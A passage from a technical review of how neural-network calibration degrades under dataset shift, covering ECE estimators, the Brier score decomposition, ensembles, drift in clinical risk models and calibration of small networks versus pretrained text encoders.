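- Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions. They then either subtract an estimate of the sampling bias or use as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The second method chose the best of three recalibration methods for 7 of 10 networks, against 3 of 10 for standard ECE.
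- Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort predictions by confidence and multiply the errors of each neighbouring pair. In a calibrated model these products average zero. If the model is overconfident, both errors tend to be negative and their product positive.
- Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a recalibration function on part of the test data and measure how much it improves the loss on the rest. On average, this improvement is never larger than the true calibration error.

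All of these methods assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence. Chatterjee and Barber explain that without such an assumption, every estimator has a large error for some distributions, no matter how large the test set is.

### What the Brier score rewards

Even a perfect estimate of ECE would not measure most of what makes a prediction useful. A model that guesses can have an ECE near zero, because its confidence is as low as its accuracy. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, therefore advise comparing ECE mainly among models with high accuracy. This matters under severe shift, where a network's output may drift towards the class frequencies of its training data. If the shifted data has the same class frequencies, ECE can improve while the model gets worse at telling the classes apart.

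The Brier score penalises such a model, and its decomposition shows why. Let p be the list of probabilities a model gives, π the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive that list, and $\bar\pi$ the class frequencies overall. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{BS}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert p - \pi \rVert^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert \pi - \bar\pi \rVert^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \bar\pi_k (1 - \bar\pi_k)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

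Meteorologists call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". A high reliability term is therefore bad, because it means more miscalibration. An accurate model usually has high resolution, while the guessing model has none.

Consider two models on a task with two equally common classes, each with its answers and errors spread evenly over both:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
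|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Large | 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.320 | 0.500 | 0.196 |

The small model has a better ECE, but the large one has a much better Brier score. Treating the Brier score as a measure of calibration would lead to the false conclusion that the large model is better calibrated. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures because the Brier score needs no bins and covers all the class probabilities, but also reflects accuracy.

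Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits in this way. An analyst could therefore report the reliability term alone, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends as a bin-free alternative to ECE. But computing this term requires the true frequencies π, which are as hard to estimate as the accuracies in ECE when a model's confidences are continuous.

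Minderer and colleagues instead regress out accuracy by fitting a straight line that predicts a model's Brier score from its classification error. They then compare how far each model lies above or below the line. A model below it has a better Brier score than its accuracy predicts. The differences between model families were largely the same as with ECE, so binning is unlikely to have produced them. However, the line depends on which models the analyst includes. If more accurate models are also better calibrated, the regression removes part of that advantage along with the direct effect of accuracy.

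### Calibration and ranking

Users often need confidence only to decide which answers to check first, and for that only the order of the confidences matters. The usual measure of this ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 means ordering no better than chance.

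A model can have a high AUROC and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with confidence 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 0.986, so it is badly overconfident. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 instead, it would be calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

Any adjustment that keeps the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling keeps this order with two classes, but with three or more it can change the order slightly, because the confidence in one class also depends on how the remaining logits are distributed. AUROC also does not compare models of different accuracy entirely fairly, since each model has different errors to detect, and the few errors of a strong model may be harder to detect.

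### When higher accuracy outweighs better calibration

Minderer and colleagues asked which model a user should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. In their scenario, the user either accepts an answer, at a cost if it is wrong, or abstains at a fixed cost, for example by passing a scan to a doctor. If the user abstains on the share r of inputs with the lowest confidence, the average cost is

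$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{error}} \cdot e(r) + c_{\text{abstain}} \cdot r$$

where e(r) is the share of all inputs on which the user accepts a wrong answer.

In one comparison, BiT-R152x4 (937 million parameters) had a classification error 0.08 lower than BiT-R50x1 (26 million), but its ECE was 0.009 higher. When the models could abstain, the larger one had the lower total penalty for errors and abstentions at abstention rates up to 70%, whatever the ratio of the two penalties. An ECE gap of 0.009 is small, so a pair with a more even trade-off is more informative. In a pair from two other families, one model's classification error was 0.03 lower and the other's ECE was 0.03 lower. The more accurate model still had the lower total penalty in most practical settings.

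However, calibration has little effect in this scenario. At a fixed abstention rate, the cost depends only on accuracy and the order of the confidences, so correcting a model's overconfidence without changing that order would not reduce the cost.

Calibration matters when the user sets a threshold on the model's confidence. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and abstaining has a loss of 1. A user who trusts the model's confidence should then abstain when it is below 0.9. If the model gives 0.95 to answers that are right only 80% of the time, the user will accept them at an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the loss from abstaining. Dataset shift makes such losses likely, because the threshold stays the same while accuracy at each confidence level falls.

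### What a fair comparison should report

- Accuracy beside every calibration result, on both the original and the shifted data.
- ECE with the type and number of bins and the size of the test set, for several bin numbers or with a bias-corrected estimator. Test sets of equal size make the original and shifted results easier to compare.
- The confidence gap with its sign.
- The Brier score or log loss, with the effect of accuracy estimated separately.
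- AUROC, or the error rate at several abstention rates.
- Results before and after temperature scaling on in-distribution data, since a difference in ECE may reflect only the level of confidence each model starts from.

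## How far calibration degrades in models trained for one task

Systematic evidence on calibration under dataset shift begins with a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. They trained neural networks for five tasks, each on that task's data alone, and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. They also compared several methods of improving uncertainty estimates. The networks that used none of these methods show how far calibration degrades by default.

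### The design of the benchmark

| Data | Model | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet, a small image network of an early design | Digits rotated or moved sideways by growing amounts |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | ResNet-20, with 20 layers | 16 types of image corruption at five intensities |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | ResNet-50, with 50 layers | The same 16 types at five intensities |
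| 20 Newsgroups, messages from discussion groups | An LSTM of size 32, which reads a text word by word | Messages from groups absent from training |
| Criteo, 37 million records of online ads | A network with three hidden layers | Random replacement of the categorical features |

A corrupted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so accuracy and ECE can still be measured on corrupted images. In the text experiment, an LSTM learned to assign messages to ten discussion groups and was right 95.5% of the time on messages from those groups. The shifted messages came from ten other groups, so none of its possible answers was right. Ovadia and colleagues could therefore only check whether the model became less certain. Most methods gave more evenly spread probabilities for the unfamiliar messages than for the familiar ones, and ensembles did so most consistently.

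Each Criteo record has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the model predicts whether the user clicks on the ad. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical feature with a random value at a fixed probability, then raised that probability in steps. This roughly imitates real advertising data, in which old categories disappear and new ones appear.

### ECE on the shifted data

Each of the two image tasks has 80 shifted test sets, made by applying 16 corruptions at five intensities. Ovadia and colleagues computed ECE on each set and reported the quartiles. A median of 0.127 means ECE was above 0.127 on half of the sets, and an upper quartile of 0.288 means it was above 0.288 on a quarter. They did not report quartiles for MNIST or 20 Newsgroups.

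| Data | Untreated, median | Untreated, upper quartile | Ensemble of ten, median | Ensemble of ten, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

With an ECE of 0.288, a network that is overconfident at every level and has an average confidence of 0.85 is right only about 56% of the time. Mild corruption did much less harm, and the lower-quartile ECE was 0.057 for both image networks. The quartiles give every corruption and intensity equal weight, so they describe this collection of test sets, not typical deployment conditions.

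ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a lower upper quartile than ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The larger network may not be the reason, because the two also differ in training data, image resolution and number of classes.

The Criteo model lost most of its value under shift. Its median Brier score was 0.385. Users clicked on about a quarter of the ads, and a constant forecast of 25% would score 0.375. On about half of the shifted sets, then, the overall click rate would have been at least as good a forecast as the model's output. Most of the deterioration came from miscalibration and not from lost discrimination. (These scores are on the scale from 0 to 2. The formula in the paper divides by the number of classes, but the published values are too large for that: on CIFAR-10 a divided score could not exceed 0.2.)

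Results on the original test data did not reliably predict results under shift. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the methods had similarly low ECE when the corruption was slight, but their ECE differed widely when it was strong. On CIFAR-10, for example, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensembles at the lower quartile but a higher one at the upper quartile. On MNIST, stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. Its success did not carry over to larger tasks. Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet, and its ECE on Criteo was 0.254.

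### Why ensembles help

Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights. Suppose five animal classifiers each answer "dog" to a clear photograph with a confidence of 0.9. Their ensemble also has a confidence of 0.9. On a blurred photograph, each classifier is still 0.9 confident in its answer, but only three answer "dog", while the other two answer "fox" and give "dog" a probability of 0.05. The ensemble still answers "dog", but its confidence falls to (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 0.56.

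In general, with M members that give class k the probabilities $p_{m,k}$ and an average of $\bar p_k$,

$$\max_k \bar p_k \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

The two sides are equal only if some class has the highest probability in every member. An ensemble is therefore never more confident than its members on average, and it is less confident exactly when they predict different classes.

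Members of an ensemble tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Training pushes them all towards the same correct answers on the training data, but their behavior on other inputs depends partly on chance. In the logistic regression of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, the part of the initial weights that training cannot change differs between members and affects predictions only on inputs unlike the training data.

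Averaging also improves the Brier score. If y is the list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, then for every input

$$\lVert \bar p - y\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert p_m - y\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert p_m - \bar p\rVert^2$$

The ensemble's score equals the average score of its members minus the spread of their predictions. If the blurred photograph shows a dog and each member splits its remaining probability evenly, the members' average score is 0.695, the spread is 0.347, and the ensemble's score is 0.348.

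ECE has no such guarantee. Lower confidence improves calibration if the members are overconfident, but worsens it if they are calibrated or underconfident. On Criteo, the ensemble had a better median Brier score than the untreated model (0.366 against 0.385) but a slightly higher ECE. The miscalibration term of its Brier score was also better than that of the other methods over most of the range of shift, so whether the ensemble was better calibrated depends on the measure.

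An ensemble has more parameters than a single network, which could explain its advantage on images. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with the wider networks already mentioned, which did no better than the originals under medium and strong corruption. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, because it doubles both the inputs and outputs of each layer. The wider network is therefore nearly as large as an ensemble of five, and five members were enough for most of the benefit. Disagreement between separately trained networks is the more likely explanation. The test provides little evidence about much larger increases in size, or about size combined with more data.

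An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation of one. Dropout needs only one trained network. It repeats each prediction (128 times for the image networks) with a different random selection of the network's units switched off, then averages the results. On CIFAR-10, its median ECE of 0.034 was about the same as the ensemble's, but its upper quartile was higher, at 0.174 against 0.110.

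### Drift over time

The shifts in the benchmark are mostly artificial, and real data may change more gently. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three ad-click prediction models on data from successive days. Their average ECE stayed between 0.007 and 0.010 for up to three days after training and did not grow steadily. In one of two test periods, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth. The ECE values are about a tenth of the median on the shifted Criteo data, although a few days is a short time for drift to develop.

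Medical researchers have followed small models for much longer. A clinical risk model predicts the probability of an event, such as death after surgery. Its calibration refers to this probability, and its AUROC measures how well it separates patients with the event from those without it, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, trained a model on answers from about 380,000 respondents to a US health survey in 2016. It estimates from 19 facts, such as age, income and smoking, whether a person has lost six or more teeth. They left the model unchanged and applied it to later surveys up to 2024:

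| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Observed cases per 100 predicted | 101 | 79 |
| AUROC | 0.864 | 0.850 |
| Brier score | 0.0936 | 0.0896 |

ECE rose fivefold, while the model's ability to rank people by risk (AUROC) hardly changed and its Brier score improved. Severe tooth loss fell from 20.2% to 16.3% of respondents over these years, and a rarer outcome reduces the uncertainty term of the Brier score. Someone who monitored only AUROC and the Brier score would have missed the loss of calibration. The model is a tool for studying populations, so no patient's treatment depended on these errors.

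The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation (EuroSCORE), which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted further. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reviews its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. For rare events, a low ECE can accompany a large relative error. The final difference of 0.048 would look small beside the ECE of a corrupted image set, but the predicted risk was 2.7 times the actual one.

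EuroSCORE's predicted mortality rose as patients' risk factors worsened, but the actual death rate fell, probably because surgery and aftercare improved. The relation between risk factors and outcome changed, so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift, and even a perfect model of the 2001 data would have become miscalibrated.

The same review describes several models that predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, including a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. Researchers trained them on admissions from 2003 and tested them up to 2012. AUROC stayed near 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

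Other models have stayed close to calibrated. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, trained five models on UK heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on operations from 2017 to early 2019. Over the whole test period, four of the five had an ECE of 0.003 or 0.004. Three of these four lost calibration by a statistically clear amount, but only by about 0.001 to 0.002 over 27 months. The fourth, a logistic regression, showed no clear loss. Monthly ECE started higher, at about 0.01, probably largely because of sampling bias, since a month has only about 2,600 operations.

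*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers sepsis, delirium and kidney injury models trained separately at two hospitals. ECE showed no clear upward trend in the test years, which ended in 2021, but at one hospital the sepsis and delirium models became less well calibrated at high predicted risks. *Emerging algorithmic bias* covers a longer period, from 2014 to 2023, and reports that accuracy and calibration worsened in all three of its models. A monitoring procedure led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model.

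Age alone therefore does not determine how badly a model drifts. The models for tooth loss, heart surgery and kidney injury in veterans overestimated risk as the outcomes became rarer. A model's users can watch for such a change by comparing the number of predicted events with the number that occurred, which does not require computing ECE.

### Unseen subtypes of known classes

A model can also meet new kinds of things that it already has a class for. Hendrycks and Dietterich devised a test of this in 2019 with 25 broad ImageNet categories, but measured only accuracy. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, added calibration and more datasets. They trained networks from scratch to recognise broad categories from some subtypes, then tested them on other subtypes of the same categories. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 come from BREEDS, and the iNaturalist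 test asks for the biological order of species absent from training. The results for ResNet-50 are:

| Data | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Average confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 0.910 → 0.607 | 0.934 → 0.823 | 0.025 → 0.217 |
| Living-17 | 0.892 → 0.568 | 0.934 → 0.844 | 0.045 → 0.276 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.840 → 0.453 | 0.881 → 0.718 | 0.044 → 0.265 |
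| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 0.762 → 0.636 | 0.866 → 0.829 | 0.103 → 0.193 |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 3.5 times as much as confidence. The other four architectures gave similar results. ECE rose slightly more for ResNet-50 than for the shallower ResNet-18 on all four datasets. On the three ImageNet-based datasets, ECE rose most for the two newest architectures, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T.

Su and colleagues then tested whether any equally large loss of accuracy would have the same effect. They applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to pictures of the seen subtypes and estimated the severity at which each corruption reduced ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. At these severities, corruption lowered confidence by an average of 0.173 across the four datasets, compared with 0.099 for unseen subtypes. Benchmarks built on corrupted images may therefore understate the overconfidence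 that uncorrupted pictures of unfamiliar things can cause.

The network's internal features suggest a reason. Su and colleagues measured how far each picture's features lay from the nearest category centre, a common test for unusual inputs. By this measure, unseen subtypes were slightly less unusual than seen ones. Training a network only on the label "bird" doesn't require it to distinguish between kinds of bird, so its features for a new kind may resemble those for familiar ones. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.931 to 0.783 on the 25 ImageNet categories.

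Accuracy and calibration degraded much more in some categories than in others. The training data had 117 subtypes of dog, and on unseen dogs accuracy was 96% and ECE was 0.022. It had only three subtypes of big cat, and on unseen big cats accuracy fell from 96% to 5% and ECE reached 0.806.

To test whether variety itself was responsible, Su and colleagues kept the number of pictures per category fixed and increased the number of subtypes from one to four. ECE on unseen subtypes fell from 0.325 to 0.258, while accuracy rose from 26% to 46%. If ECE is close to the confidence gap here, as it was in their main results, average confidence rose from about 0.59 to 0.72, so greater variety improved calibration by raising accuracy more than it raised confidence.

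Pretraining may reduce this loss of calibration. Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, froze its weights and trained only a new output layer for the 25 categories. ECE on unseen subtypes then rose by 0.128 instead of 0.192. Accuracy fell almost as much as before, but confidence fell more, by 0.145 instead of 0.112. Learning finer labels is probably not the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-100 and the two BREEDS sets, networks that learned the seen subtypes before the broad categories lost about as much calibration as the others. The pretrained network had also seen hundreds of other ImageNet classes, and this wider variety may have helped.

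Pretraining on ImageNet is still narrow when the test uses ImageNet categories. Neither Su and colleagues nor Ovadia and colleagues tested a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images or a large collection of text, so their results cannot show whether broad pretraining would reduce the overconfidence further.

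## Text classifiers: small networks compared with pretrained encoders

Many text classifiers now start from a pretrained encoder, a transformer that has learned to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. Developers then add an output layer and fine-tune the whole network. Desai and Durrett (2020) made the first direct comparison between such encoders and small task models under dataset shift in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*.

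### Two small networks against BERT and RoBERTa

The small models were DA (Decomposable Attention), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), with 4 million. The encoders were BERT and RoBERTa, with about 110 million each. RoBERTa closely resembles BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on more text. DA and ESIM start from pretrained GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words and are learned from a large text collection. In BERT and RoBERTa, pretraining covers the whole network.

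Desai and Durrett chose three tasks, each with one dataset for training and a second one for the shifted test:

- Natural language inference: the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training set, SNLI, comes from image captions, while MNLI covers many genres of speech and writing.
- Paraphrase detection: the model decides whether two texts mean the same. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and TwitterPPDB contains pairs of tweets.
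- Commonsense reasoning: the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The training set is SWAG. HellaSWAG is a harder version built to exploit statistical biases in pretrained models.

The results are averages over five training runs, in percent, without any recalibration:

| Original → shifted data | Measure | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | Accuracy | 84.63 → 57.12 | 88.32 → 60.91 | 90.04 → 73.52 | 91.23 → 78.79 |
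| | ECE | 1.02 → 8.79 | 1.33 → 12.78 | 2.54 → 7.03 | 1.93 → 3.62 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | Accuracy | 85.85 → 83.36 | 87.75 → 84.00 | 90.27 → 87.63 | 91.11 → 86.72 |
| | ECE | 3.37 → 9.79 | 3.65 → 8.38 | 2.71 → 8.51 | 2.33 → 9.55 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | Accuracy | 46.80 → 32.48 | 52.09 → 32.08 | 79.40 → 34.48 | 82.45 → 41.68 |
| | ECE | 5.98 → 40.37 | 7.01 → 19.57 | 2.49 → 12.62 | 1.76 → 11.93 |

The encoders had the lowest ECE on MNLI and HellaSWAG, but ESIM did slightly better than both on TwitterPPDB. On SNLI itself, DA was the best calibrated of the four. Its ECE of 1.02% leaves little to improve, since even a perfectly calibrated model would probably score between 0.5% and 1% on a test set of 4,923 pairs.

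Much of RoBERTa's calibration advantage on MNLI comes from its accuracy. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy cannot exceed its ECE, so the table gives bounds on average confidence. DA's average confidence was at least 83.6% on SNLI and at most 65.9% on MNLI, a fall of at least 17.7 points. If RoBERTa was overconfident at every confidence level on MNLI, its average confidence fell by 7 to 11 points. In that case, DA's confidence fell further than RoBERTa's, but its accuracy also fell further, by 27.5 points compared with 12.4.

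HellaSWAG allows a clearer comparison of confidence because DA, ESIM and BERT were almost equally accurate on it, at 32% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. BERT's lower ECE on HellaSWAG therefore cannot be a by-product of higher accuracy. BERT's average confidence fell by at least 29 points from SWAG to HellaSWAG. If the small models were overconfident at every confidence level on HellaSWAG, ESIM's average confidence changed by less than 8 points between the two datasets, and DA's rose by about 20 points or more.

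The size of this advantage is uncertain, however. Desai and Durrett also tested the encoders on the other half of the HellaSWAG data, which they had set aside for development. On that half, BERT's ECE was only 2.24% and RoBERTa's 5.71%, and RoBERTa was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% on the first half. Each half has about 5,000 questions, so chance cannot explain a 17-point difference in accuracy. The halves probably contain different kinds of question, and there are no results for DA and ESIM on the development half.

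On TwitterPPDB, accuracy fell by less than 5 points for every model, yet ECE rose to between 8% and 10%. Desai and Durrett's temperature fits show that BERT and RoBERTa were overconfident on the tweets, so their confidence probably rose slightly while their accuracy fell. One possible reason is that TwitterPPDB counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, which differs from how Quora's pairs were labelled, and a model cannot learn about this change from broad pretraining.

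Some of the differences in the table are also smaller than the variation between training runs. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022) reprints the encoders' results with standard deviations. On MNLI, RoBERTa's ECE is 3.62 ± 3.2, and BERT's standard deviation is 2.1, which is larger than its 1.8-point lead over DA. ESIM's 0.13-point lead over BERT on TwitterPPDB is negligible. RoBERTa's 9-point lead over ESIM on MNLI is much harder to attribute to chance.

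The comparison cannot show which property of the encoders helped, because RoBERTa has almost 290 times as many parameters as DA, a different architecture and far more pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa are more closely matched and differ mainly in pretraining. RoBERTa had a lower ECE than BERT on MNLI, about the same on HellaSWAG and a higher one on TwitterPPDB. However, Desai and Durrett used weight decay when fine-tuning RoBERTa but not BERT, and Guo and colleagues had found that reducing weight decay worsens calibration.

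### Size among pretrained encoders

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, varied size while keeping pretraining the same. They fine-tuned five versions of BERT, from 4 million to 110 million parameters, that share their pretraining data and type of architecture. They added ALBERT, which has as many layers as BERT-base, the largest of the five, but only 12 million parameters because all its layers use the same weights. The table gives their results without recalibration, in percent:

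| Encoder (layers, width) | ECE on SNLI | Accuracy, SNLI → MNLI | ECE, SNLI → MNLI | ECE, QQP → TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2, 128) | 2.61 | 47.73 | 19.64 | 8.89 |
| BERT (4, 256) | 3.64 | 56.57 | 15.61 | 10.03 |
| BERT (4, 512) | 3.63 | 57.61 | 14.55 | 9.01 |
| BERT (8, 512) | 4.46 | 63.13 | 15.43 | 8.84 |
| ALBERT (12, 768) | 0.86 | 67.09 | 8.36 | 8.05 |
| BERT-base (12, 768) | 2.70 | 69.88 | 7.25 | 7.59 |

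Later papers cite this work for opposite conclusions. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2023) cites it as showing that smaller encoders give more reliable predictions, while *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) cites it as showing that calibration improves with size. The first reading fits the in-distribution results, where the smallest encoder had a lower ECE than BERT-base on four of six tasks. The second fits the results on shifted data, where BERT-base had the lowest ECE in both tests, by a wide margin on MNLI and a narrow one on TwitterPPDB.

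BERT-base was much better calibrated than the smallest encoder on MNLI, again mainly because it made fewer mistakes on the new genres. From SNLI to MNLI, its accuracy fell 19 points, while the smallest encoder's fell 34. If both were overconfident throughout, their average confidence fell by similar amounts, about 15 points for BERT-base and 17 for the smallest encoder. On TwitterPPDB, where all six encoders were right 86% or 87% of the time, size made little difference to ECE.

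ALBERT's result suggests that parameter count matters less than how the network uses its parameters. With 12 million parameters, it came close to BERT-base on MNLI, and its ECE was little more than half that of the eight-layer BERT. ALBERT's pretraining differs somewhat from BERT's, which may also have helped.

Dan and Roth's smallest encoder has about as many parameters as ESIM, so results from the two papers can be roughly compared at equal size. Both papers trained models on SNLI and tested them on MNLI, and their results for BERT-base are similar (an ECE of 7.25% in one and 7.03% in the other). On MNLI, the small encoder had an accuracy of 48% and an ECE of 19.6%, while ESIM, which has no pretrained network, had an accuracy of 61% and an ECE of 12.8%. Pretraining therefore gave no visible advantage at this size. The sizes don't match exactly, because most of the encoder's 4 million parameters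 are word vectors, while the count for ESIM probably leaves out its GloVe vectors, so the part that processes whole sentences is probably larger in ESIM.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the effect of size in five families of encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Each family has a base version with 109 to 140 million parameters and a large version with 335 to 350 million. Within a family, both versions were pretrained on the same task and the same amount of text. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each version six times on each of three tasks. The shifts were from film reviews to restaurant reviews, from MNLI to SNLI, and from SWAG to HellaSWAG.

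The large versions tended to have a slightly higher ECE than the base versions on in-distribution data and a lower one on shifted data. On SWAG, however, the large versions were clearly better calibrated even without a shift. The large versions also made fewer errors on both kinds of data. Under shift, models with fewer errors tended to have a lower ECE, so accuracy may again explain much of the advantage.

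The five base versions that Xiao and colleagues compared are similar in size, so their results also give some evidence about the effect of pretraining. BERT was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text and the others on 85 to 161. On in-distribution data, BERT had the highest ECE of the five in all three tasks. But XLNet, which was pretrained on as much text as RoBERTa and ELECTRA, had the largest increase in ECE under shift, so the pretraining task may matter as well as the amount of text. XLNet is trained to predict words in varying orders, whereas ELECTRA, which had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE throughout, is trained to detect words that another network has replaced.

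Ensembles also seem to improve calibration less when their members are pretrained. Averaging five fine-tuned encoders reduced ECE less than Xiao and colleagues expected from earlier work on networks trained from scratch. The five encoders start from the same pretrained weights, so they probably make similar mistakes and disagree less on unfamiliar text.

### Larger encoders with worse calibration

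Larger encoders do not always have an advantage under shift. Yang, Roth and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, to find the answer to a question in a given passage. They trained the models on English questions and tested them on questions in 12 languages (XQuAD) or nine (TyDiQA). TyDiQA's questions also come from a different source than the training data.

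| XLM-R | Parameters | XQuAD, exact match | XQuAD, ECE | TyDiQA, exact match | TyDiQA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 125 million | 54.93 | 12.38 | 50.04 | 14.78 |
| Large | 355 million | 56.02 | 21.60 | 56.91 | 20.27 |

The accompanying text states that calibration improves with size, but the table shows the opposite for XLM-R. On XQuAD, the large model's accuracy was only 1 point higher than the smaller model's, but its ECE was 9 points higher. If both models were overconfident throughout, the large model's average confidence was about 10 points higher. The strict accuracy measure counts an answer with even one extra word as wrong. This probably makes both models look more overconfident than they are, but it does not explain why the larger one looks so much worse.

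In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) found a similar pattern in encoders of a more recent design. The six models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and choose from a list of options that changes with each question. Stekel tested them on 209 tasks, 145 of which had no counterpart in the training data. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 53.9%, but ECE also rose, from 6.9% to 19.1%. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, average confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy.

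The smallest model's low ECE is unimpressive, because a uniform guess over the options had an ECE of 3.8% on the same tasks. The Brier score penalises such uninformative predictions, but it does not favour the larger models either. On the 145 new tasks, all six models scored between 0.621 and 0.658, no better than the 0.619 of a uniform guess. On another set of tasks, Stekel found that the larger models' confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to accept, but the measure used also improves when a model simply makes fewer errors.

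The kind of shift may partly explain why Stekel's results differ from Dan and Roth's. Dan and Roth's models were tested on new sentences from a familiar task, while most of Stekel's tasks were new. Stekel found no trend with model size on four new text-classification datasets, which are closer to Dan and Roth's test. ECE was 6.1% for the smallest model, 16.1% for the 150-million-parameter model and 4.3% for the largest.

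These results are compatible if size raises both accuracy and confidence. In Dan and Roth's test on MNLI, accuracy rose by 22 points from the smallest encoder to BERT-base, more than enough to offset the higher confidence. For XLM-R on XQuAD, accuracy rose by only 1 point. A larger encoder is therefore likely to be better calibrated under shift only where its size makes it much more accurate.

### What recent studies add

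Several studies from 2026 repeat parts of Desai and Durrett's comparison. Those that include a small classifier test it without a deliberate shift, and their results conflict. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier that counts words and short phrases had an ECE of 12.3% to 15.9%, compared with 4.1% to 9.6% for a fine-tuned encoder. The encoder's training included temperature scaling, which may account for some of the difference.

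*No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026) reports the reverse for predicting depressive symptoms at age 23 from essays that people wrote as children. A simple model based on word frequencies passed a statistical test of calibration that six of seven pretrained encoders failed. The essays contain little information about the outcome, and the encoders' AUROC was below 0.7. When the signal is this weak, a flexible model can easily become overconfident by fitting chance patterns in the training data.

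A smaller network can be less well calibrated than a larger one. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) compares versions of BERT that detect inconsistencies in medical reports. Those with six or more layers had an ECE of about 3%, while a version with four layers had 16.5%.

The recent studies that do test a shift compare pretrained encoders only with each other. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), BERT and RoBERTa learn to distinguish human from machine-written answers in one collection of texts and then classify another:

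| Training → test | BERT, accuracy | BERT, Brier score | RoBERTa, accuracy | RoBERTa, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 → HC3 | 90.4% | 0.091 | 96.8% | 0.030 |
| ELI5 → ELI5 | 93.9% | 0.057 | 96.5% | 0.033 |
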